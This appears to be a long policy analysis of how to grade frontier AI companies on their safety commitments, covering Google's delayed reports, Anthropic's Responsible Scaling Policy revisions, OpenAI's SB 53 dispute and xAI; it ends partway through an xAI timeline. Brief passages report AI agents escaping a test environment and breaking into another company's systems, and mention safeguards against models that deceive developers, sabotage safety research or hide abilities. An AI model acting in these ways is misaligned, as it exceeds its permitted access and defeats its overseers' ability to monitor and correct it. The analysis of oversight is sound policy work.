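| Did it happen again? | Yes, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not with its successor, ChatGPT agent | Not with GPT-5.5 Instant |

A grader should answer the second question first, because a company cannot break a promise that didn't apply. If the promise did apply, failing to run tests should lower the company's grade far more than publishing late, and fixing the lapse promptly should reduce the penalty. By that standard, Google's lapse was moderate and mostly repaired, and OpenAI's delay with deep research was minor.

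GPT-4.1 is hard to grade because a grader who counts only broken promises might not penalize OpenAI for it, even though the public learned less about its dangerous capabilities than about those of the other two models. A scorecard needs a separate measure of how well a company documents its releases, whether or not it promised to. Otherwise a company can improve its record by arguing that its promises don't cover a model.

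Google's other releases suggest that late safety reporting is a habit rather than an accident. In April 2025 Google also released Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without a report, and a spokesperson said one was "coming soon", according to Dataconomy. Thomas Woodside, a critic quoted by Dataconomy, pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

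These lapses should carry their 2025 dates, because practice has changed since, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came out on 17 July 2025, the day the product launched. In 2026 OpenAI published cards for GPT-5.5 and its Instant version. In February of that year it also retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, but made no change at that time for developers who use the model in their own software. The clearest recent evidence on Google comes from the AI Safety Index, which recorded in 2026 that the company still had not said when its outside tests took place, although the parliamentarians had asked for such dates the year before.

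## Anthropic's pause promise: scoring a commitment before it is tested

Graders can soon check a promise to publish a safety document with every major release, but a promise to stop building a model that has become too dangerous may not be tested for years. Anthropic made a promise of the second kind in September 2023, reached its first trigger in May 2025 without having to stop, and withdrew the promise's unconditional form in February 2026. Graders had to decide how much credit to give the promise while it was in force, and now have to decide how much withdrawing it should lower Anthropic's grade.

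### Nine versions of one policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the company as writing that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since then.

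| Version | Date | Main change to the if-then commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; made a model's ability to copy itself and survive alone a reason for more tests instead of a trigger |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
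| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Made promises to delay depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Added that Anthropic may pause in other cases; revised the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let an outside trust request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again |

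Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with an unconditional pause. Under it, Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) had risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the ASL-3 safeguards.

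If those safeguards were late, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. If it was training another model at least as capable, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

Anthropic's pause promise was narrower than many people supposed. The company could resume training once its security was good enough, even if its protections against misuse were not. In the opening summary, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A footnote near the end let it lower those safeguards in response to a rival, so a grader who read only the summary would have overrated the promise.

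### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

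The ASL-3 deployment standard guards against misuse. To meet it, Anthropic built automated filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The ASL-3 security standard guards against the theft of model weights by criminals, terrorists and other attackers without a state's full resources. Anthropic narrowed this standard on 14 May, the same month it had to meet it.

Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. It defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore stopped covering the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the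 main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that few employees would be capable of a theft anyway.

The main evidence that the policy worked is the filters. Anthropic says it developed them to comply, the whole standard proved feasible, and some other companies have since adopted similar filters for biological weapons. If that is right, a conditional promise from 2023 produced a safeguard in 2025, when Anthropic could have argued that the danger was unproven.

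The case that Anthropic adjusted the policy to fit rests on timing. Its reasons for excluding more insiders that spring would have applied just as well in October 2024, when it set out which attackers the standard covered. Six weeks before the security change, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. If it had kept that promise, it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it built Claude Opus 4.

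A late change can still be honest, since companies often learn what a standard requires only when they try to meet it. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, but it did not say in the changelog whether it could have met the earlier wording, which is what a grader most needs to know. I would score the two standards separately, recording that Anthropic met the misuse standard as promised and met the security standard just after lowering it. Neither standard tested the promise to pause, since Anthropic, by its own account, put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost and never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

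### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic moved the most demanding safety requirements into the recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. Its promises to delay remain only in an appendix and apply only to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

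| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | No delay |

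Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause until it met the security standard, whatever its competitors did, but under 3.0 it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic's promise does not cover a situation in which careful developers stop while careless ones carry on. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The promise to match careful competitors may rarely apply, because it requires all of them to be careful. If three competitors were close and each had an independent 70% chance of showing that it had contained the risk, all three would do so only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Anthropic may go ahead largely because others pose similar risks, but it must then publish its comparison and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it also consults on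 changes to the policy.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that ambiguous test results were a weak argument for getting others to act, that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. A RAND report describes the security needed to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

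That last point is to its credit. The collective action argument is harder to assess, because it depends on how much competitors copy a leading company. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition for staff and customers spreads responsible practices, and that this effect is very strong. If so, a credible promise to pause might also have spread. The two arguments are compatible only if companies copy easy precautions much more readily than demanding ones. That is plausible, but it would mean that Anthropic's example influences competitors least when the stakes are highest.

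Anthropic later changed the wording again, and since version 3.1 it has said that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its appendix doesn't cover. Nobody could show that it had broken this promise, because it could consider pausing and then decide not to.

Anthropic has also revised the definition of a highly capable model twice. In version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a doubled pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). A constant pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. If a chip shortage halved the pace while AI researchers doubled it, the overall pace would stay the same and the second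 test would not be met. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so the promise attached to it may also be hard to grade.

### The same charge against four companies

The Future of Life Institute accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening their pause pledges too, on evidence that varies between the companies.

| Company | What a reviewer said had changed | Institute's recommendation on pausing |
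|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A commitment to pause alone became "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors | Reverse the change |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour | None |
| Google DeepMind | It has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions | Reverse the change |
| Meta | It has backslid on pause commitments | None |

The charge against OpenAI is narrower than the headline suggests, because OpenAI still promises to halt development at its Critical level. But that promise is weaker than it appears if OpenAI can relax its requirements when a competitor lacks them. The institute also reports that all the developers allow themselves to apply their policies less strictly when competitors don't follow similar practices. It doesn't quote the old and new clauses for Google DeepMind and Meta in its findings, so readers can't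 tell how far either company's promise now depends on competitors.

The institute also applied its harshest quotation too broadly. In the detailed findings, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The summary presents the same words as the reviewers' view of all four companies, and Axios reported them as the panel's opinion.

The underlying worry is still sound, because if each of four companies will keep strict safeguards only while the others do, one company that drops its safeguards frees the other three to drop theirs. But conditional promises like those Stein-Perlman suggested can also help, since a company that would never stop alone might agree to stop alongside its competitors. Such a promise needs a clear condition and a way to verify whether it has been met.

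The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. The Future of Life Institute objects that such proposals depend on many companies stopping at once and don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without a defined trigger, a grader can score only the sentiment.

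### Four ways to score an untriggered promise

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with a strong promise on outside testing but few testers and a small security budget, is still a year from crossing its biological threshold. Its competitor Dunmore, also hypothetical, has made a weaker promise that its own staff will test the safeguards before release. Dunmore has already hired those staff and rehearsed a delay.

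The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for both companies under four rules. All the numbers are illustrative. In the last column, Larkfield has withdrawn its promise and says only that it will "consider" waiting for outside testers.

| Scoring rule | Larkfield | Dunmore | Larkfield after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit for the text | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| No credit until tested | Blank | Blank | Blank |
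| Credit for visible preparation | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Quality × chance of being kept | 80 × 0.4 = 32 | 50 × 0.9 = 45 | 30 × 0.9 = 27 |

If graders give full credit for a policy's text, Larkfield comes out well ahead. SaferAI's ratings come close to this rule, and a grader can apply it to every company on the same day. But Larkfield gets its 80 points without hiring anyone, because an ambitious promise requires almost nothing of a company until its trigger is met.

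Withholding credit until the trigger arrives removes that temptation, but readers then learn nothing about either company while there is still time to fix its preparations. Even a blank score, which is fairer than a zero, would have been hard on Anthropic before May 2025 if, as the company says, the policy was already leading its staff to build better safeguards.

Before a pause promise is tested, graders can check whether the company has prepared to keep it. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees, which an auditor could check against the payroll. It also promised to write procedures for pausing training and to run exercises. A company that has rehearsed a pause knows who would give the order and which customers it would have to tell. Anthropic left the promise of procedures and exercises out of its governance commitments in version 3.0,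 and this omission attracted much less attention than the change to the pause commitment itself.

Version 3.0 did add a public list of dated goals. One was to get better at finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's chemical and biological filters, so that its internal methods at least matched the combined efforts of the outsiders its bug bounty programme pays to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Dated goals are easier to grade than a promise that applies only under certain conditions, because the date always arrives and the conditions may not. But Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. Preparation is also stronger evidence that a company is able to keep a promise than that it will choose to.

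Multiplying a promise's quality by the chance that the company will keep it accounts for both questions, and it puts Dunmore ahead. The rule's weakness is that the ranking can change with the estimate of that chance. If one grader gave Larkfield a 30% chance and another gave it 70%, its score would be 24 or 56, below or above Dunmore's 45. Graders who use this rule should publish the estimate as a range, with the reasons for it.

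Those reasons can come from evidence available before the trigger: what the company would lose by keeping the promise, whether the text has escape clauses, who can order a stop, how well the company has prepared, and what it did when it had to act on earlier promises. For Anthropic at the end of 2025, the ASL-3 filters would have raised the estimate, while the late change to the security standard and the footnote about competitors would have lowered it. Multiplication is the best of the four rules as long as graders explain their estimate this way, because otherwise readers can't see that the single number depends on a guess.

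### What withdrawal costs

When Larkfield withdraws its promise, it loses 50 points under the rule that gives full credit for the text. It loses no points under the rules that count only tested promises or only preparation, because it has not yet faced a test and its staff and budget have not changed.

When graders multiply a promise's score by the chance that it will be kept, Larkfield drops only from 32 to 27, because they gave the old promise just a 40% chance. If they had given it a 90% chance, the score would have dropped from 72 to 27. A company therefore loses most by withdrawing a promise that people had good reason to believe. If graders had given the old promise less than about a 34% chance, withdrawing it would have raised the score, since 80 × 0.34 is roughly 27.

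A broken promise can do harm if employees, regulators or competitors relied on it, but this calculation scores it as zero. Suppose graders instead score a broken promise at minus 20 points. The new, weaker promise, which has a 10% chance of being broken, is then worth 25 points (27 minus 20 × 0.1). The old one is worth more only if its chance of being kept is above 45%. The more harm a broken promise does, the stronger the case for withdrawing a doubtful one early.

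The main objection to penalising withdrawal is that it discourages companies from revising their promises honestly. Giving full credit for a policy's text, as in SaferAI's ratings, has the same effect. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. Anthropic also had an unusually good reason to revise. It had never written most of the ASL-4 requirements, so part of what it withdrew was a promise to meet a standard that didn't exist yet.

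Critics reply that withdrawing a promise near its trigger is itself a form of conduct. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. A company that revises a promise years in advance may have learned something, but one that waits until the promise is about to require a sacrifice has shown how it behaves under pressure. A grader who ignored this would discard some of the best evidence available.

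Anthropic's own account puts it closer to the second case. The company wrote that its models had in some cases "clearly approached" the policy's thresholds, and that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. The withdrawal was not a lapse, because the policy allowed Anthropic's board to change it and the company published the new text with its reasons. But given the timing, graders should lower their estimate of how likely Anthropic is to keep its next promise that requires a sacrifice.

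Graders could protect honest revision by holding a company to its old promise for a year after the company withdraws it. A company that revises early loses nothing, because no trigger arrives during that year. A company that withdraws its promise just before the trigger still fails if it then does what it had promised not to do. The same rule could cover changes to a standard. Graders would then have judged Claude Opus 4 against the security wording that Anthropic replaced in May 2025.

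For the pause promise, the year would run until February 2027. Graders would ask whether any newer model had crossed one of the thresholds in version 2.2, and whether Anthropic had the safeguards that version required. If Anthropic had never defined those safeguards, graders would have to leave the answer blank. They would also need Anthropic's help, since the company holds most of the evidence.

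### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic has since held back even though no fixed commitment required it to. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, as one of the systems companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Neither version 2.2 nor 3.0 of the policy set a threshold for cyberattacks, so a grader who looked only at kept promises would have missed this decision. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused some training, and Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator who wished they had acted before their systems got out of control.

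On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay it called proactive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model follows people's intentions and values). It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the field must slow down.

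This is conduct evidence in Anthropic's favour. It weakens the claim that the company dropped its promise because it would never stop. But a six-week delay at a time it chose is a much easier test than an open-ended pause while competitors catch up. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a great sacrifice.

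A grader should credit the delay as conduct without restoring the points for the old promise, because Anthropic remains free to decide differently next time. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders can check whether six weeks have passed, but Anthropic will judge its own progress. Its executives would also have made the decision under version 2.2, but they would have had to measure their security against a published standard.

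## OpenAI and California's SB 53: does grading breaches punish those who promise more?

Anthropic could withdraw its pause promise without penalty because the promise was part of a voluntary policy. Since January 2026, however, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has let the state fine a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. The first public allegation of a violation, against OpenAI, came within six weeks. It shows a difficulty with grading companies on their breaches, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can breach.

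### What the law makes enforceable

SB 53's strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers". According to the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must also have taken in over $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The law leaves the framework's content to the company, so a developer can set its thresholds high or low.

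Once a company has published its framework, it must follow it. Only the Attorney General can sue, and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for not publishing a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about risks or compliance, not reporting a serious incident, or not complying with the company's own framework. A company has a defence if it made a wrong statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. That defence covers only statements, so on the statute's face, a company that breaks its framework through an honest misreading has still broken the law.

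Legislators softened the bill before it passed. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that added the good-faith defence and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2030, but the enacted text omits this. The maximum fine is now less than a day's revenue even for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day.

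The law also lets a company weaken its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore fine a company for breaking a promise but not for openly withdrawing one.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

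A High rating under the Preparedness Framework triggers safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, lists three sets of safeguards for cybersecurity: security controls, protections against misuse if OpenAI releases the model, and protections against misalignment if it uses the model internally on a large scale. The third set guards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by leaving out this third set.

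OpenAI's defense depends on how the framework is read. In the system card, the company called the existing wording "ambiguous" and accepted that readers might think a High cybersecurity rating alone required the misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

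The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. The April 2025 commentary had interpreted the framework in much the same way ten months before the dispute. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding*, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode both found it unambiguous. But the commentary added "probably" after its mention of the misalignment safeguards, so at least one close reader already had some doubt.

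Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good grounds to decide that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits in the card that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, backed by its own experts' judgement. The same card reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI assumed the worst about cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, and argues that it should have done the same for autonomy. OpenAI's experts may have been right about the model, but it is hard to defend being less cautious about autonomy than about cyber capability.

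OpenAI's actual safeguards are much less disputed. It had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months, but the monitoring was not in real time and could not prevent harm. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal use. So if the framework did require the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI itself published the main evidence that it lacked them.

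OpenAI also clarified the rule only when it first applied. If the note changed the framework, SB 53 gave OpenAI 30 days to publish the modified version and its reasons for the change. If the note only explained what the framework already meant, a court would still have to decide whether the original words could support that reading. A grader should treat the episode as a probable lapse of moderate severity, since the text favours the critics but OpenAI had some monitoring in place and nobody has linked any harm to the gap.

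### No ruling, and newer allegations

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since. Its separate November lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims is also undecided.

In May 2026, OpenAI changed which document the law covers by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. In its reported reply in February, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not argue that it fell outside the law.

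Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. The new framework describes three risk tiers for assessing models, but OpenAI had not assigned one to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied.

Parts of this allegation are weaker than they sound. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it has not defined any for harmful manipulation, one of the framework's four risks. Its second and third tiers for cyberattacks closely match the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI did publish ratings on that scale.

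Loss of control is the serious gap because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, before or when they deploy a new model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed this risk under its new framework, and if it didn't assess the risk, it needs to explain how it followed the framework.

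Other officials have also opened inquiries. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. In August, attorneys general from several states had written to OpenAI about an AI agent that escaped a test environment. In their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that the environment was secure. A scorecard should list inquiries like these as open and deduct no points for them, because officials use them to find out whether a company broke the law.

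### Three companies and four ways to count

Mowshowitz believes OpenAI broke its framework, but he sees a problem with penalising the company for it. SB 53 lets the public hold OpenAI to its word, he writes, but "we are punishing OpenAI for having a good initial set of commitments" and for admitting that it had not met them. A competitor that had never promised misalignment safeguards could have released the same model without breaking its own framework.

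Three hypothetical companies show how much the scoring rule matters. Company A makes 40 promises and keeps 36, Company B makes five and keeps all five, and Company C makes none.

| Scoring rule | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of its own promises kept | 90% | 100% | Blank |
| Promises kept, out of a common list of 40 | 90% | 12.5% | 0% |
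| The same list, minus three points per breach | 60% | 12.5% | 0% |

Counting breaches puts A last, although it has kept seven times as many promises as B. C ties for first without doing anything. This rule gives companies a reason to delete their frameworks, or at least every sentence that an outsider could check.

The share of promises kept is fairer to A, but B still ranks first, and A could reach 100% by dropping the four promises it found hardest. C gets no score, so readers may overlook the company that has promised least. The share is still useful for judging how far to believe a company when it makes a promise, but it should appear beside a measure of how much the company has promised.

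If the common list consists of A's 40 promises, and B's five are among them, A scores 90%, B 12.5% and C zero. Grading on a common list means companies no longer gain by promising little or nothing, but it treats a broken promise the same as one the company never made.

The last row corrects this by awarding one point for each kept promise and deducting three for each breach, so A has 36 minus 12, or 24 points out of 40. A still leads B easily, and would stay ahead with any deduction below 7.75 points per breach. With a three-point deduction, a company gains on average from making a promise only if its chance of keeping it is above 75%. Graders can therefore choose a deduction that discourages reckless promises without rewarding a company for making none.

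All four rules treat every promise as equally important, which a sensible grader would not do. A's four breaches could all be late reports, or they could include releasing a model it had promised to withhold. SB 53 scales its penalties by severity, and a scorecard should scale its deductions the same way.

### Who writes the common list

With a common list, much of the judgement lies in choosing the items rather than counting breaches. Suppose a grader used a list of ten, with B's five promises and five of A's, including all four that A broke. If A had promised none of B's five, it would score 10% and B 50%, even though neither company's behaviour had changed.

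A company also gets no credit for a safeguard that the list's writers did not think of. If A invented a better way to detect a misaligned model and promised to use it, A's score wouldn't change until someone added that item to the list. C might run excellent tests without promising them and score zero. Graders could grade actions instead, as AI Lab Watch did, but they would need evidence that companies often keep private.

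In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher makes the Midas Project's case that developers should not set their own safety standards. In US financial reporting, an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI. The government would define the outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the technical methods. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues instead that SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones.

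Ball's objection is a good reason for keeping technical details out of a statute, but not for letting each company set its own standard. An expert body could revise its list every few months. It would be hard to keep such a body independent, though, because few people have the expertise and companies want to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists 13 writers and five advisers. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI.

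A demanding list can also favour large companies. OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, and Fortune (2026) quotes it as saying that its stronger safeguards came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". The head of a company that sells AI control systems told Fortune that competitors might be less able to absorb these costs. That is a reason to give smaller companies more time or help, but not to award them points for safeguards they don't have.

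### Do companies promise less when a breach has a price?

The best evidence that they do comes from Anthropic. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked only the legal document would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because the company had designed that document to be easy to comply with.

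OpenAI's two documents show a similar division. OpenAI says it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and it calls its tiers for loss of control largely exploratory. In the framework's mitigation section, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it does not explicitly repeat its voluntary promise to halt development at the Critical level.

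Two companies are not enough to establish a general pattern, and the Midas Project is a critic of both. A company may also have a good reason to keep a separate legal document. OpenAI uses one text to meet both Californian and European rules. That text covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are not among the three main categories of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so it is broader than the framework in some respects, though softer in others. Companies also wrote vague frameworks well before SB 53 existed, so a legal penalty cannot be the only cause of the vagueness.

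Researchers could run a better test by using SaferAI's criteria to score the voluntary and legal documents of every company that has both, and checking whether the legal one is consistently weaker. They could then compare companies that SB 53 covers with companies it doesn't, before and after the law took effect. The claim that penalties make promises vaguer is plausible and has some support, but nobody has measured the effect yet.

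A burdensome promise can also affect how a company tests its models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But the same pressure exists wherever a company decides for itself whether a condition applies, as OpenAI did with long-range autonomy.

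Vague wording makes a breach hard to prove even when the facts look bad. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first answered that the existing ones applied because the mode ran on the older model. It later added that it had run further safety tests. A grader can reasonably criticise Google for publishing so little, but cannot show that Google broke its promise without a numerical threshold for "material" or the results of those tests.

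The wording of a threshold can cause the same trouble. After an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems in July, several experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed but said the wording left room for argument (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its internal red lines*). The threshold refers to attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in July were serious enough. OpenAI had put the same phrase into its legal framework two months earlier.

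Graders can respond by scoring both documents. They should check whether a company follows the stronger policy, even if it is voluntary, and record separately which promises the law can enforce. A company would then gain nothing on the scorecard by moving its firmest promises out of the legal document. It would still face less legal risk, although SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and that ban could cover its claims about a voluntary policy.

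### What a legal minimum changes

Supporters of legal minimums answer that a law can remove the advantage of making no commitments. California's legislators gave this as a reason for SB 53, finding that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. If Company C were a large frontier developer, it could no longer keep a clean record by promising nothing, because failing to publish a framework would itself violate the law.

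OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. To meet Californian and European requirements, the company wrote down tiers for loss of control, which SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. Critics can now ask where the results are. A grader who counted only breaches would deduct points from OpenAI for an omission that would not have been a breach a year earlier, even though the public can now hold the company to more.

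The minimum covers safety reports as well as frameworks. A large developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break the law. The statute exempts access that a company gives others mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption would hardly cover Google's "experimental" release to the general public.

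Developers can still benefit from saying nothing where the law doesn't apply. A developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to publish a framework. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the July break-in fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the narrower coverage a mistake.

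SB 53 ensures that the developers it covers have a framework, but not that the framework is detailed. Ziosi treats the level of detail as one of the things California still has to decide when it implements the law. The state could start by requiring promises that outsiders can check, such as the date of each test and the safeguard that each threshold triggers. If every large developer had to state these, OpenAI would no longer be easier to fault than its competitors just because it had written down more.

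## xAI: a published framework beside a record of incidents

Elon Musk's company xAI published one of the few numerical safety limits that outsiders could check, and about a week later it released a model that exceeded the limit. The company's safety framework barely addressed the harms xAI is best known for, which came from its chatbot, Grok. Grok answers users publicly on X, the social network under the same ownership, so its failures are unusually visible. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.

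| Date | Promises and documents | Events |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI signs the Seoul commitments | |
| February 2025 | Draft framework, with an update planned within three months | |
| May 2025 | No update by the planned date | Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations |
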